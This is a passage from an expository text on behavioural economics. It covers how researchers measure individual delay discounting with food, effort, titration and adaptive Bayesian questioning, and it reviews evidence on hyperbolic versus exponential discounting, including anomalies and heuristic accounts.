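Some researchers avoid the problem by offering things that people cannot easily save or borrow, most simply food and drink. McClure and colleagues kept people from drinking for three hours, gave them salty snacks, and then let them choose between squirts of juice delivered a few minutes apart. The participants drank the juice as it came, so the experimenters knew when they consumed it.

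Augenblick, Niederle and Sprenger had participants divide tasks between future weeks, then let some of them change the plan when the time to work arrived. This showed how participants discounted effort in advance and whether they kept to their own schedule. Cohen and colleagues report that people generally discount food and other direct rewards more steeply than money, and that present bias is stronger with food and effort.

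These tasks don't remove every difficulty. A person who eats ice cream in the laboratory may skip her afternoon snack, and one who finishes a tedious task may take a longer break. Utility curvature matters too, since a second helping is rarely as good as the first. The results also may not carry over to money. In another experiment by Reuben, Sapienza and Zingales, people's discount rates for chocolate explained only 12 percent of the variation in their discount rates for money. Questions about effort are probably the better guide for software that schedules someone's work, but using the answers to manage her savings would be risky.

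| Format | Length | Main assumptions | What it identifies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching | One answer per delay | Linear utility; the person can name an equivalent amount | One point on D(t) |
| Choice list | Six choices per delay in Andreoni and colleagues' version | Linear utility; a single switching point | A range for D(t) at that delay |
| Monetary Choice Questionnaire | 27 choices | Linear utility; hyperbolic discounting | k |
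| Double price list | 24 choices about dates and 20 about lotteries in Andreoni and colleagues' version | The same curvature for risk and time; payments spent on arrival | δ, β and curvature |
| Convex time budget | 45 budgets in Andreoni and Sprenger's version; 24 in Andreoni and colleagues' | A particular form of utility; an assumed or estimated level of other spending; payments spent on arrival | δ, β and curvature |
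| Direct method | One comparison of two runs of payments for each point on the curve | Each payment adds the same utility in every week; payments spent on arrival | D(t), without measuring utility |
| Food or drink | One session if delays last minutes | Known or assumed curvature; no offsetting consumption elsewhere | Discounting of that good |
| Effort | Several weeks | Known or estimated cost of effort; no offsetting rest elsewhere | Discounting of effort, and changes of plan if participants can revise |

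## Choosing questions adaptively and fitting a discount function to one person

Many questions on a fixed list have easily predicted answers. Someone who takes $50 today over $80 in 30 days will almost certainly take $60 today over the same $80, so asking about the $60 adds little. An adaptive procedure uses each answer to choose the next question, so it can ask more about options that the person values almost equally. These questions are the most informative, but people answer them less consistently, and a good procedure has to allow for mistakes.

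### Titration

Titration changes one feature of a choice step by step until the person is roughly indifferent. Ahn, Gu and colleagues (2020), in *Rapid, precise, and reliable measurement of delay discounting*, describe the usual adjusting-amount procedure, which they call a staircase. A person might first choose between $400 now and $800 in a year. If she takes the $400, the immediate offer falls by $200. If she takes the $200 too, it falls by $100, and if she then prefers to wait, it rises by $50, to $150. The next two steps are $25 and $12.50. The six choices narrow the immediate sum she values as much as the delayed $800 to a range $12.50 wide. Repeating this at seven delays, from a week to ten years, takes 42 choices and gives seven points on her discount function, if her utility is proportional to dollars.

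Koffarnus and Bickel (2014), in *A 5-trial adjusting delay discounting task*, reduced the number of choices to five by keeping the amounts fixed and adjusting the delay. The task takes less than a minute. In the version that *Executive and motivational pathways to ADHD traits in the general population* (2026) describes, a person first chooses between ¥50,000 now and ¥100,000 in three weeks. If she chooses the larger sum, the next question might move it to two years away, and if she chooses the smaller, to one day away. Five answers select one of 2⁵ = 32 possible delays. *Choice Bundling Increases Valuation of Delayed Losses More Than Gains* gives their range as one hour to 25 years. The selected delay estimates how long a payment takes to lose half its value. On a hyperbolic curve, a payment delayed by t keeps 1/(1 + kt) of its value, which is ½ when kt = 1, so k is one divided by the selected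 delay.

Both procedures treat every answer as correct, so an early mistake can cause a large error. Suppose a two-year delay halves a payment's value to her, but she misreads the first question and takes the money now. Every later question then has a delay of less than three weeks. She chooses to wait each time, so the task ends with a delay just under three weeks and a k about 35 times too high. She can't correct the first answer, and the result wouldn't show that she made a mistake.

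### One answer that fits several functions

Like a switching point in a choice list, a single half-value delay fits more than one discount function, even if the person makes no mistakes. Suppose the task finds that a man values $100 in 12 months at $50 now, and that dollars measure his utility. An exponential function with δ = 0.5 a year fits this answer exactly, and so does a hyperbolic one with k = 1/12 a month. A quasi-hyperbolic function with β = 0.7 and δ = 0.714 a year also fits. The three functions give very different values at other delays:

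| Delay before he receives $100 | Exponential | Hyperbolic | Quasi-hyperbolic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | $94.4 | $92.3 | $68.1 |
| 12 months | $50.0 | $50.0 | $50.0 |
| 60 months | $3.1 | $16.7 | $13.0 |

To tell whether a person discounts exponentially or hyperbolically, a program could ask, "$10 now or $100 in 60 months?" The exponential discounter takes the $10, because the later payment is worth only $3.1 to him, while the hyperbolic discounter waits. A one-month question would separate them only if the immediate offer were between $92.3 and $94.4, and few people could answer that reliably.

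The same one-month delay is better for detecting present bias. Offered $80 now or $100 in a month, the quasi-hyperbolic discounter takes the $80 and the other two wait. The 60-month question hardly helps, because the hyperbolic and quasi-hyperbolic values are less than $4 apart. So the best next question depends on which functions the program has not yet ruled out.

### Updating beliefs after each answer

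A Bayesian program starts with a prior, which gives a probability to each discount function and to each possible value of its parameters. It also needs a rule for how often people choose the option they value less. Ahn and colleagues use a logistic rule:

P(wait) = 1/(1 + exp[−θ(V_later − V_now)])

Here V_later and V_now are the present values of the two payments, and θ measures how consistently the person chooses. When θ is 0 he chooses at random, and when θ is large he almost always chooses the option he values more. When the two values are equal he is equally likely to choose either.

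After each answer, the program multiplies each candidate's probability by the probability of that answer if the candidate were correct, then rescales the results to add up to 1. These updated probabilities are the posterior. The program then calculates how much each possible next question would reduce uncertainty about the candidates on average, and asks the one with the largest expected reduction. It repeats these steps until it has asked a set number of questions or the estimate is precise enough.

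Suppose the program considers only the exponential and the hyperbola from the example, gives each a probability of 50 percent, and sets θ at 0.2 per dollar. For "$10 now or $100 in 60 months?", the logistic rule gives the exponential discounter a 20 percent chance of waiting and the hyperbolic discounter a 79 percent chance. If the man waits, the probability that he is hyperbolic rises to

0.79/(0.79 + 0.20) ≈ 80 percent.

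Without noise, the same answer would have settled the matter. If the program repeats the question and he waits again, the probability rises to 94 percent. If he takes the $10 the second time, it drops back to about 51 percent, because the two answers almost cancel. A mistaken answer therefore costs the program about one question, whereas in a titration it can ruin the whole estimate. (The calculation assumes that his mistakes are independent. If he simply remembers his first answer and repeats it, the second answer adds nothing, so it is better to vary the amounts.)

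Either answer to "$93 now or $100 in one month?" would raise the probability of the possibility it favors only from 50 to about 55 percent. The uncertainty between two equally likely possibilities is one bit. The program asks the 60-month question because it removes 0.27 bits of that uncertainty on average, while the one-month question removes 0.008 bits.

The example treats the 12-month value as exact, but a real program can only estimate it. An exponential discounter would also tend to wait for the $100 in 60 months if his δ were above 0.63 a year, which would make $100 in 12 months worth more than $63 to him. If the program has only narrowed the 12-month value to between $40 and $65, this remains possible, so his decision to wait is weaker evidence for the hyperbola. The program may need to ask another 12-month question before the 60-month question becomes useful. A full program therefore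 updates the functions, their parameters and θ together.

The prior can also exclude a person's true k. In a study of patients in treatment for addiction, Ahn and colleagues initially capped k at 0.1, and some patients' estimates reached that cap. After 15 patients they raised the cap to 1, and no later patient's estimate reached it. If an estimate falls at the edge of the permitted range, the program should widen the range and ask more questions.

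The logistic rule is also an assumption, and evidence from Andreoni and colleagues suggests that rules of this kind can exaggerate how randomly people choose. None of their 64 students switched more than once in a price list about dated payments. The researchers then simulated answers from a similar probabilistic rule, using parameters estimated from the students' price lists and lotteries, and 86 percent of the simulated students switched more than once. The real students could see all six rows of a list at once, which makes it easy to be consistent, so the rule may work better for questions that arrive one at a time. A program will ask more questions than it needs if it assumes too much noise, and will become confident in a wrong answer if it assumes too little.

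### How published methods perform

*Dynamic Experiments for Estimating Preferences* (Toubia, Johnson and colleagues, 2013) introduced DEEP, one of several procedures that research groups have built on these principles. DEEP estimates the quasi-hyperbolic function. According to UBC Sauder's page on DEEP, the version for time preferences has 20 choices between two payments and takes the average respondent about three minutes. In an online experiment, Toubia and colleagues tested how well DEEP and a price-list method predicted choices that neither had used. For time preferences, the two predicted equally well, but DEEP took significantly less time.

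DEEP also uses other people's answers. It assumes that individual values of β and the discount rate vary around a population average, and estimates that average and the spread around it from all the respondents. It then moves each person's estimate part of the way towards the average, and further when her answers are few or inconsistent. Suppose that the logarithm of k has a standard deviation of 1 across the population, and that one woman's answers alone determine hers with a standard deviation of 0.4. If both distributions are normal, the best estimate gives 86 percent of the weight to her answers and 14 percent to the average. Moving estimates towards the average usually improves accuracy, but it makes an unusual person look more ordinary than she is.

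*Dynamically Optimized Sequential Experimentation* (Chapman, Snowberg and colleagues, 2024) presents a similar method, DOSE, which chooses a separate sequence of questions for each participant. The paper reports that DOSE's estimates of people's risk and time preferences are more stable over time than those from established methods, and that in simulations DOSE was about twice as accurate. The experimenter knows the true parameters in a simulation, but simulated participants make only the kinds of mistake the experimenter programmed.

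Ahn and colleagues give the most detailed evidence on repeatability. Their method, adaptive design optimisation, assumes a hyperbolic function. Participants chose between $800 after a delay and a smaller sum immediately, with the program setting the delay and the smaller sum. They completed the task twice in the same visit, and the researchers measured how closely the two estimates of log k agreed. A reliability of 1 means that the estimates were identical. The students and patients also completed the staircase twice.

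| Participants | Choices needed for reliability of 0.9, adaptive method | Highest reliability, adaptive method | Highest reliability, staircase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 58 students, first visit | 7 | 0.96 | 0.90 |
| The same students a month later | 6 | 0.98 | 0.95 |
| 35 patients in treatment for addiction | 11 | 0.97 | 0.89 |
| 808 online workers | 11 | 0.97 | Not tested |

Ten to twenty adaptive choices took no more than about two minutes. At the students' second visit, the staircase needed 39 choices to reach a reliability of 0.9. The adaptive estimates were also more precise. At the first visit, the posterior standard deviation of log k averaged 0.12 (about 13 percent uncertainty in k), compared with 0.41 (about 50 percent) for the staircase. Among the online workers, who answered in less controlled conditions, the adaptive method's standard deviation was higher, at 0.34.

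These results probably make the method look slightly better than it is. The researchers excluded people whose answers produced unusually uncertain estimates, including 71 of the 808 online workers, but planning software can't exclude its user. High reliability also doesn't show that the discount function is right. As in the Monetary Choice Questionnaire, the smaller sum was always immediate, so someone with strong present bias could receive the same misleading k both times. Ahn and colleagues say that nobody had rigorously tested the reliability of the five-choice task, so its speed is not yet a good reason to prefer it.

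The most informative questions are hard to answer, and answering several in a row may tire or annoy a person. When participants answered consistently, the adaptive program narrowed its search in fewer than ten choices and would then have repeated almost the same question, so Ahn and colleagues inserted easy questions to break up the sequence. Planning software could stop once the search has narrowed, or use the remaining questions to test a different discount function.

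### Choosing a function for one person

The program still has to decide which function to use. It can't just choose the one that fits the answers best, because extra parameters make a function fit more closely. The quasi-hyperbolic function becomes exponential when β = 1, so with the best choice of β it always fits at least as well as the exponential. It can fit better even if the person has no present bias, because β can adjust to a few mistaken answers.

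Held-out prediction removes much of this advantage. The program leaves out one answer, fits each function to the rest, and records the probability each function gives the missing answer. It repeats this for every answer and multiplies each function's probabilities together. If one function gives the left-out answers a typical probability of 0.75 and another gives them 0.72, the first makes a set of 20 answers only about 2.3 times as likely as the second does. That is weak evidence, and 20 answers about one person will often not provide stronger evidence.

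The held-out questions should also resemble the decisions the program will make. If all the questions had delays of a year or less, the exponential and hyperbolic functions in the example might predict the held-out answers about equally well, but they would still differ by a factor of five on the value of a payment in 60 months. A program that manages retirement savings needs some questions about long delays, even if people find them hard to imagine. Adaptive procedures can help, since Ahn and colleagues note that the same method can choose questions to distinguish between functions instead of refining the parameters of one.

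A quicker alternative is to fit each function to all the answers and subtract a penalty for each parameter. Under the Akaike information criterion, an extra parameter must raise the log-likelihood by more than 1. Under the Bayesian information criterion, the increase must exceed half the logarithm of the number of answers, which is 1.5 for 20 answers. By this stricter rule, β is worth including only if it makes the 20 answers at least 4.5 times as likely. These penalties don't help choose between the exponential and the hyperbola, because each has one parameter. Both criteria also rely on approximations that work best with many answers.

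When the evidence is weak, the program doesn't have to choose at all. After the man in the example waited once, the hyperbola had a probability of 80 percent. The program can value his $100 in 60 months at

0.8 × $16.7 + 0.2 × $3.1 ≈ $14.

This average is less likely to be badly wrong than the value from either function alone, and it changes smoothly as more answers arrive. The program should still keep the separate values. If an offer is attractive at $16.7 but poor at $3.1, and he couldn't easily reverse the decision, asking him another question would be better than acting on the average.

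When a program has few answers from one user, choosing the function that best fits everyone's combined answers can give the wrong shape for every individual. Suppose there are two exponential discounters, one with δ = 0.9 a year and the other with δ = 0.5. Their average weights are 0.70 after one year, 0.53 after two and 0.31 after five. A hyperbola with k = 0.43 a year gives 0.70, 0.54 and 0.32, so their pooled answers would look almost perfectly hyperbolic even though neither person discounts hyperbolically. At long delays the impatient person contributes almost nothing to the average, so the pooled discount rate falls towards the patient person's rate.

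Pooling can also hide differences that matter for prediction. When Andreoni and colleagues pooled all their students' budget choices, the estimates matched 45 percent of those choices, 30 percentage points fewer than separate estimates for each student. Neither set of estimates was fitted to the students' price-list choices, and there the pooled estimates were right 81 percent of the time and the separate ones did only 5 points better. Some of the 30-point gap may therefore have come from the separate estimates fitting each student's mistakes. Partial pooling like DEEP's is a sensible compromise, provided the program checks the shape of the discount function against each person's own answers.

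### How many comparisons are enough

Chase and Prasad (2018), in *Learning Time Dependent Choice*, study how the number of answers a learner needs depends on what it assumes about the discount function. In their first setting, the learner does not choose the questions. It sees randomly drawn pairs of payment plans, each plan with a payment in every one of T periods, and is told which plan the person prefers. It must then predict her choices between new pairs drawn from the same source.

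The number of comparisons it needs grows with the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, which is the largest number of comparisons for which a model could fit every possible pattern of answers. If a model can fit any pattern, a good fit is no evidence that it will predict the next answer. Chase and Prasad show that, with T periods, the VC dimension is between T − 1 and T + 1 for a discount function that can take any decreasing shape. For the exponential, hyperbolic and quasi-hyperbolic functions, it is only about log₂(T − 1). Increasing the number of periods from 12 to 120 therefore raises the VC dimension roughly tenfold for the unrestricted function, but only from about 3.5 to 7 for the other three.

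The reason is easiest to see for exponential discounting. The difference in value between two plans is a polynomial in δ. With 60 periods it has at most 59 roots, so the person's preference between the two plans can change at most 59 times as δ moves from 0 to 1. For n pairs of plans, an exponential discounter could therefore give at most 59n + 1 of the 2ⁿ possible patterns of answers. With ten pairs, that is at most 591 out of 1,024, so the exponential function can't fit every pattern and can fail the test. The unrestricted function can fit every pattern on some sets of 59 comparisons.

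A learner that chooses its own questions can do far better. Chase and Prasad show that for one-parameter functions such as the exponential and the hyperbola, the number of questions need not depend on the number of periods. The learner fixes a payment at one date and searches for the payment at another date that the person values equally, halving the range of possible amounts with each answer. If the range starts at 0 to 1, seven answers reduce its width to less than 0.01. Titration uses the same search, which explains how a handful of choices can be enough to estimate k.

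The result assumes that the form of the function is known and that people never make mistakes, and both assumptions are unlikely to hold exactly. If the man in the example discounts exponentially and the program uses a hyperbola, a perfect search at 12 months still gives the wrong value at 60 months. If each answer had a 10 percent chance of being wrong, all seven would be right only 48 percent of the time. Mistakes are more common late in a search, when the choices are closer and a mistake does less damage, but a program should still allow for more questions than the theoretical minimum. Ahn and colleagues' results suggest that 10 to 20 questions are enough to estimate k well on a given day. Distinguishing between functions will usually take more, because it requires questions about several delays.

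### How long the estimate lasts and what it predicts

An estimate that is reliable within one visit may be out of date a month later. Ahn and colleagues found that the reliability of the students' adaptive estimates was more than 0.95 within a visit but around 0.8 between visits about four weeks apart. Reliability between visits reached that level within ten choices and then stopped improving, so more questions on the first day would not have helped. Ahn and colleagues also cite test–retest correlations between 0.7 and 0.8 for the Monetary Choice Questionnaire, which has 27 fixed questions, after 5 weeks and after 57 weeks. These correlations are a different statistic from a different group of students, but they suggest that adaptive questions save time without making the estimates much more stable over time.

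A reliability of 0.8 leaves a lot of uncertainty about one person. If we treat it as an ordinary correlation, the standard deviation of her log k next month, given today's measurement, is still 60 percent of what it would be for a stranger from the same population, since √(1 − 0.8²) = 0.6. A program that relies on a very precise posterior from today would therefore be overconfident about her future preferences. It should widen the distribution as time passes and ask a few new questions before an important decision.

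Some of the change is temporary. *Hunger increases delay discounting of food and non-food rewards* (2019) reports an experiment in which people answered adaptive questions about money, food and music downloads, once after fasting and once in a control condition. They discounted food and non-food rewards more steeply when hungry. So a user may seem more impatient if software asks its questions just before lunch rather than an hour later, and the same might be true before payday. Spreading the questions over several days would give a better average and show how much the person's discounting varies.

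The estimate may not carry over from one kind of outcome to another either, as the comparison of chocolate and money showed. Still, *Measuring delay discounting in humans using an adjusting amount task* reports that people who discount one commodity steeply tend to do the same with others. Answers about money are therefore a reasonable starting point for a prior about other outcomes, but the program should still ask about those outcomes directly. If it helps someone choose a medical treatment, it should ask how she weighs side effects now against better health later, because her k for cash may be a poor guide to that choice.

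Measured discounting is linked to what people do outside the questionnaire, but usually only weakly. For instance, *Delay discounting predicts COVID-19 vaccine booster willingness* (2025) found a link between people's answers to a staircase task and their willingness to have another vaccination. In their review, Cohen and colleagues conclude that measures of time preference and self-regulation almost always explain less than 5 percent of the differences between people in behaviour that involves trade-offs over time. Many of the results are statistically significant, but this shows only that the link is unlikely to be zero.

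Explaining 5 percent of the variation corresponds to a correlation of about 0.22. A program that used such a measure to predict how much its users save would reduce its typical error by only about 2.5 percent, compared with predicting the average for everyone. If the measure has a reliability of 0.8 and its errors are random, removing all of them would raise the explained share only from 5 to about 6 percent. Cohen and colleagues likewise expect better methods to improve prediction only slightly, because many things besides time preference affect complex choices. A program that wants to predict whether a woman will keep to a savings plan would probably learn more by asking about her income, debts and upcoming expenses than by asking twenty more questions about payments now and later.

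## Evidence on the shape of discounting in choices about money

When people choose between sums of money at different dates, the yearly discount rate calculated from their answers is usually high for short delays and much lower for long ones. This pattern is the main evidence that people discount hyperbolically. Researchers have found it in almost every setting they have studied, but a person's answers can show it for several reasons, some unrelated to how she values the future.

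### Thaler's question and the first fitted curves

In 1981 the economist Richard Thaler asked people to imagine a $15 prize they could have today and name the larger prize that would make waiting just as attractive. Collins reports in *Exponential discounting anomalies* that the median answers were $30 for a wait of three months, $60 for a year and $100 for three years. If utility is proportional to dollars, the continuous annual discount rate is ln(30/15)/0.25, or 277 percent, for the three-month wait, 139 percent for the one-year wait and 63 percent for the three-year wait.

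The table compares these answers with three discount functions. The exponential and the hyperbola each have one parameter, set here to match the one-year answer. The generalised hyperbola has two parameters, so it can also match the three-month answer.

| Wait | Median answer | Exponential (δ = 0.25 a year) | Hyperbolic (k = 3 a year) | Generalised hyperbolic (α = 8, γ = 5.05) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
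| 3 months | $30 | $21 | $26 | $30 |
| 1 year | $60 | $60 | $60 | $60 |
| 3 years | $100 | $960 | $150 | $114 |

The exponential function's prediction for the three-year answer is off by a factor of almost ten. The hyperbolic function's prediction is much closer, but people's answers changed even less with the delay than it predicts. Fitted separately, the three answers give k values of 4, 3 and 1.9 per year.

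Neither averaging across people nor utility curvature of the form c^a explains the hyperbolic pattern in these medians. Averaging the answers of different exponential discounters can produce a hyperbolic curve, but taking the median does not, assuming that the people who answered about each delay were alike. If everyone discounted exponentially, the person with the middle δ would give the middle answer at every delay, so the medians would also lie on an exponential curve. Correcting for utility curvature lowers all three rates in the same proportion, so the pattern remains.

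Psychologists had a different test, which they first used on animals. James Mazur let pigeons choose between a small amount of grain after a fixed delay d and a larger amount after a longer delay, which he adjusted until the bird chose each about equally often. Call the amounts S and L and the adjusted delay d′. For an exponential discounter the gap between the two delays stays the same however long d is. A hyperbolic discounter is indifferent when S/(1 + kd) = L/(1 + kd′), which gives

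d′ = (L/S)·d + (L/S − 1)/k.

Suppose a pigeon is indifferent between a small reward after a short delay and one three times as large after a longer delay. If the short delay increases by 10 seconds, the long delay must increase by 10 seconds to keep the pigeon indifferent under exponential discounting, and by 30 seconds under hyperbolic discounting. Mazur's pigeons accepted larger increases in the long delay than in the short one, which is evidence against exponential discounting that doesn't require fitting a curve.

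Kris Kirby made the same comparison for people's choices about money. In some of his experiments, participants bid for delayed payments in auctions where the winner pays the second-highest bid, so nobody gains by bidding less than a payment is worth to them. The hyperbola fitted most individuals better than the exponential. Joel Myerson and Leonard Green improved the fit further by raising the denominator to a power, giving 1/(1 + kt)^s. This is the generalised hyperbola with α = k and γ = sk. An s below 1 flattens the curve at long delays, which is needed to fit Thaler's medians.

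None of these fits shows why the rate falls. Suppose a man discounts exponentially at 20 percent a year, but wants an extra $10 for the trouble of collecting any delayed payment. He would ask for $25.77 in three months, $28.32 in a year or $37.33 in three years instead of $15 now. An analyst who doesn't know about the $10 would calculate yearly rates of 216, 64 and 30 percent, and would find that a hyperbola fits his answers much better than an exponential.

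### Many experiments and 61 countries

The rates in Thaler's experiment look absurdly high, and the published literature probably overstates how impatient people are. Matousek, Havranek and Irsova (2021), in *Individual Discount Rates*, collected 927 estimates from 56 experimental studies. The mean yearly rate was 80 percent and the median 37 percent. Less precise estimates tended to be higher, as one would expect if researchers discard implausible results. A noisy experiment can produce a negative discount rate or an enormous one, and researchers may be more likely to publish the enormous one because a negative rate looks like a mistake.

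After correcting for selective reporting, Matousek and colleagues prefer a mean of 33 percent. The difference matters to a planner because, with exponential discounting, a benefit five years away has a weight of 0.05 at 80 percent a year and 0.24 at 33 percent. But the correction is uncertain. Four of their methods gave means between 15 and 33 percent, and another gave 63 percent. Only 539 of the estimates came with a standard error, so they approximated the standard errors for the rest. Many experiments also never offer a choice that could reveal a negative rate, so their lack of negative results isn't evidence of selective reporting.

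The meta-analysis gives little help in choosing a function. Whether a study used a hyperbolic or an exponential model was not among the eleven features that best explained the differences between estimates. Collins describes a more relevant comparison across studies, in which the discount factor has no relationship with the length of the horizon once studies with horizons of a year or less are excluded. A hyperbola predicts that the factor should keep rising with the horizon. With k = 1 a year, the average yearly factor is 0.50 over one year, 0.70 over five and 0.86 over twenty. So most of the decline in the discount rate may happen within the first year. This is weak evidence, though, because studies with long and short horizons differ in many other ways.

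*The globalizability of temporal discounting* (Ruggeri, Panin and colleagues, 2022) tested the pattern with 13,629 people in 61 countries. Some earlier international studies had more than 50,000 participants but covered fewer kinds of choice. Each participant in the 2022 study first chose between about a tenth of an average monthly household income now and 110 percent of that sum in a year. For Americans, the choice was $500 now or $550 later. The later offer then rose to $600 and then $750 for those who took the money now, and fell to $510 and then $505 for those who waited. Later questions used each person's switching point to test for specific anomalies. All the choices were hypothetical.

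Ruggeri and colleagues found discounting in every country. On a scale from 0 to 19, where higher scores mean more impatience, national averages ran from 7.1 in Japan to 14.1 in Argentina. Differences between countries accounted for no more than 20 percent of the variation in scores, so a program could infer little about a person's discounting from her nationality. The exception was countries with severe inflation, where people strongly preferred immediate gains. That preference need not reflect impatience, because if prices rise by 50 percent in a year, $550 at the end of the year buys what $367 buys today.

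One of the anomalies, which Ruggeri and colleagues call present bias, was the reversal that hyperbolic discounting predicts. A person takes $500 now over $550 in a year, but prefers $550 in two years to $500 in one. Between 14 and 40 percent of the whole sample showed this reversal, so most people did not. This is only weak evidence against hyperbolic discounting, because with these sums a hyperbolic discounter reverses only if her k lies between 0.100 and 0.111 a year. With a higher k she takes the earlier payment both times, and with a lower one she waits both times. A quasi-hyperbolic discounter with a yearly δ of 0.95, by contrast, reverses whenever β is below about 0.96. Using each person's own switching point makes the test more sensitive, but the steps between the offers were coarse.

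The rates are also hard to interpret without knowing how many people made the opposite switch. A participant who tossed a coin for each of two questions would give any particular pair of answers a quarter of the time. Some of the anomalies in a large online survey must come from random answers like these, even though Ruggeri and colleagues removed almost half of the 25,877 responses for haste, incompleteness or failing an attention check.

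### Effects of amount, sign and interval

Other regularities in the same survey are more troublesome, because hyperbolic discounting can't explain them any better than exponential discounting can.

The magnitude effect is that people discount large sums less than small ones. A person may take $500 now over $550 in a year, yet wait a year for $5,500 rather than take $5,000 now. If utility is proportional to dollars, the first choice implies that D(12 months) is below 500/550, or 0.909, and the second implies that it is above 0.909. No discount function satisfies both. A utility function of the form c^a doesn't remove the contradiction, because the threshold for both choices becomes (500/550)^a. Ruggeri and colleagues found this pair of answers in 13.8 percent of their participants.

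People discount losses less than gains, which is called the sign effect or gain–loss asymmetry. Someone who takes $500 now over $550 in a year may also choose to pay $500 now rather than $550 in a year. The first choice requires D(12 months) to be below 0.909, and the second requires it to be above. In Ruggeri and colleagues' survey, 40.1 percent of participants answered this way, and it was the most common anomaly in 49 of the 61 countries. Matousek and colleagues also found lower discount rates when experimenters framed the choice as a loss. A program that estimated k from questions about prizes and then used it to schedule debt repayments would probably overestimate how much the person wants to delay paying.

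A fixed cost of waiting would explain both effects. Suppose a woman discounts exponentially at 5 percent a year but would give up $60 to avoid the nuisance of having a payment outstanding, whether she owes it or is owed it. Receiving $550 in a year is then worth about (550 − 60) × 0.95 = $466 to her now, so she takes the $500. The nuisance is small relative to $5,500, so she waits for that. If she owes the money, delaying costs her the equivalent of (550 + 60) × 0.95 = $580, so she pays the $500 now. Her dislike of outstanding payments could therefore produce the steep early drop in her curve, the magnitude effect and the sign effect. This is an illustration, not an established explanation, but it shows that the shape of the curve alone establishes little about how she discounts.

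Subadditivity is the finding that people discount a delay more when an experimenter divides it into parts. Suppose a person gives a weight of 0.8 to the delay from now to 12 months, and 0.8 to the delay from 12 to 24 months. Together these imply a weight of 0.64 for the full two years, but she gives 0.72 when asked about the two years directly. This is inconsistent with every discount function described in the earlier sections, because the weight on the second year is by definition D(24)/D(12), and multiplying it by D(12) gives D(24) whatever the shape of D.

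Subadditivity can also lead an experimenter to mistakenly infer hyperbolic discounting. If he asks this person only about waits that start today, he calculates a rate of 22 percent a year over 12 months and 16 percent over 24, and concludes that her discount rate falls with delay. But she discounts the second year as much as the first. Her answers depend on how long the interval is, not how soon it starts, so she has no tendency to reverse her plans as the dates approach.

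Ruggeri and colleagues found subadditivity in 10.7 percent of participants, ranging from 2.7 percent in Lebanon to 20.7 percent in New Zealand. They used stricter criteria for subadditivity than for the other anomalies, so these figures aren't directly comparable with the rates for the others.

### Heuristics in place of discount functions

If no discount function fits people's choices, they may not be using one, as Keith Ericson, John Myles White, David Laibson and Jonathan Cohen argued in *Money Earlier or Later?* (2015). They proposed a rule that compares the two options directly instead of calculating their present values. It measures the difference between the two sums, and between the two delays, in both absolute and percentage terms, then adds up the four differences using weights fitted to people's choices.

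The rule produces several of the anomalies without further assumptions. Suppose a person chooses between $50 today and $80 in 30 days. The delays differ by 30 days, which is 200 percent of their 15-day average. If both payments move 60 days later, the difference is still 30 days but only 40 percent of the average delay, so waiting seems a smaller sacrifice and the person may switch to the $80. The rule also produces the magnitude effect. If both sums are ten times larger, the percentage difference between them stays the same but the dollar difference grows from $30 to $300, which favours waiting.

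Ericson and his co-authors reported that their heuristic predicted new choices better than the exponential, hyperbolic and quasi-hyperbolic functions. Dirk Wulff and Wouter van den Bos disputed this conclusion in a 2017 reply. As with comparisons among discount functions, the result can depend on whether the analyst pools people's answers. A program with one user can avoid the dispute by testing the heuristic and a discount function on that user's held-out answers. Either may predict better, but the heuristic gives no estimate of how much the person cares about next year.

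### Valuing payments that shrink

The dispute over heuristics leaves open whether the hyperbolic pattern has anything to do with time. Enke, Graeber and Oprea (2024), in *Complexity and Time*, tested this with questions that involve no wait, which they call atemporal mirrors. They took an ordinary question, such as what $50 in 12 months is worth, and replaced each month with a 4 percent reduction in the payment. Participants then valued "$50 shrunk 12 times", and the experimenters paid the shrunken amount immediately.

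A mirror has a correct answer. The $50 is worth 50 × 0.96¹², or $30.64, so anyone who accepts $25 instead loses $5.64. The correct values lie on an exponential curve with δ = 0.96, which was close to the monthly discount factor the researchers estimated from choices about real delays. Impatience, temptation and doubts about future payment can't affect the answers, because there is no future payment, but the arithmetic is much like that of exponential discounting.

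Enke and colleagues recruited 500 people through Prolific, an online platform for research participants. Each person completed 18 choice lists about delays of up to seven years and the 18 corresponding lists about shrinking, in random order. In each list, the alternative to the later or shrunken payment fell in steps of $2, down to $2. The choices about delays were hypothetical, and the researchers told participants to assume that the money was certain to come. Participants had a one in five chance of a bonus, which could depend on one of their choices about shrinking. To keep one task from influencing the other, the researchers compared the shapes using only the task that each person did first, which left 254 people for delays and 246 for shrinking.

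The mirrors produced almost the same hyperbolic pattern as the delays. People undervalued payments that shrank a few times and overvalued payments that shrank many times. Enke and colleagues converted each answer into the share of its value that a payment loses per year, counting twelve steps as a year. With each additional year, this share fell by 5.6 percentage points for delays and 4.8 points for mirrors. A table in their appendix gives 5.8 and 5.1 points. The decline was therefore about 86 to 88 percent as strong when nobody had to wait.

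Even plain carelessness would bend the curve this way. Suppose that four in five answers are exactly right and the fifth is a random row of the list, with an average of about half the full payment:

| Times the payment shrinks | Correct value, share of full payment | Average answer | Yearly loss implied by the average answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96% | 87% | 82% |
| 12 | 61% | 59% | 41% |
| 84 | 3% | 13% | 26% |

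The correct yearly loss is 39 percent in every row. After one step, the right answer is near the top of the list, so most errors are too low. After 84 steps, it is at the bottom, so errors can only be too high. Enke and colleagues favour a richer account, in which people fall back on rough rules that respond too little to the number of steps. Under either explanation, answers shift towards the middle, whether the steps are months or multiplications.

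People tended to give similar answers in both tasks. After removing the differences between questions, Enke and colleagues found a correlation of 0.34 between a person's valuation of a delayed payment and her valuation of its mirror. They note that other researchers found about the same correlation when people answered the same questions about delays twice, several months apart. That is high for a task with no delay, although it corresponds to only about 12 percent of the variation. Part of the correlation may come from the shared format, because someone who habitually switches near the middle of a list will do so in both tasks.

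### Confident answers and harder questions

A mirror can show that mistakes are enough to create the pattern, but people might still discount real delays hyperbolically for other reasons. Enke and colleagues therefore looked for signs of error in choices about real delays. After each list, they asked 645 people how certain they were that their true valuation lay in the interval they had chosen. They also repeated two lists at random points in the session. Participants expressed some doubt about 75 percent of their decisions and gave a different answer to 60 percent of the repeated lists.

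The hyperbolic pattern was much stronger in decisions that people had doubts about. As the delay grew from about one month to about 84 months, the implied yearly loss fell by a factor of 4.5 in those decisions and by a factor of 2 in decisions made without doubt. A factor of 2 is still a sizeable decline, although Enke and colleagues describe the confident participants as nearly exponential. That description better fits the decisions with neither doubt nor inconsistency, where the decline was only a tenth as strong as among the rest.

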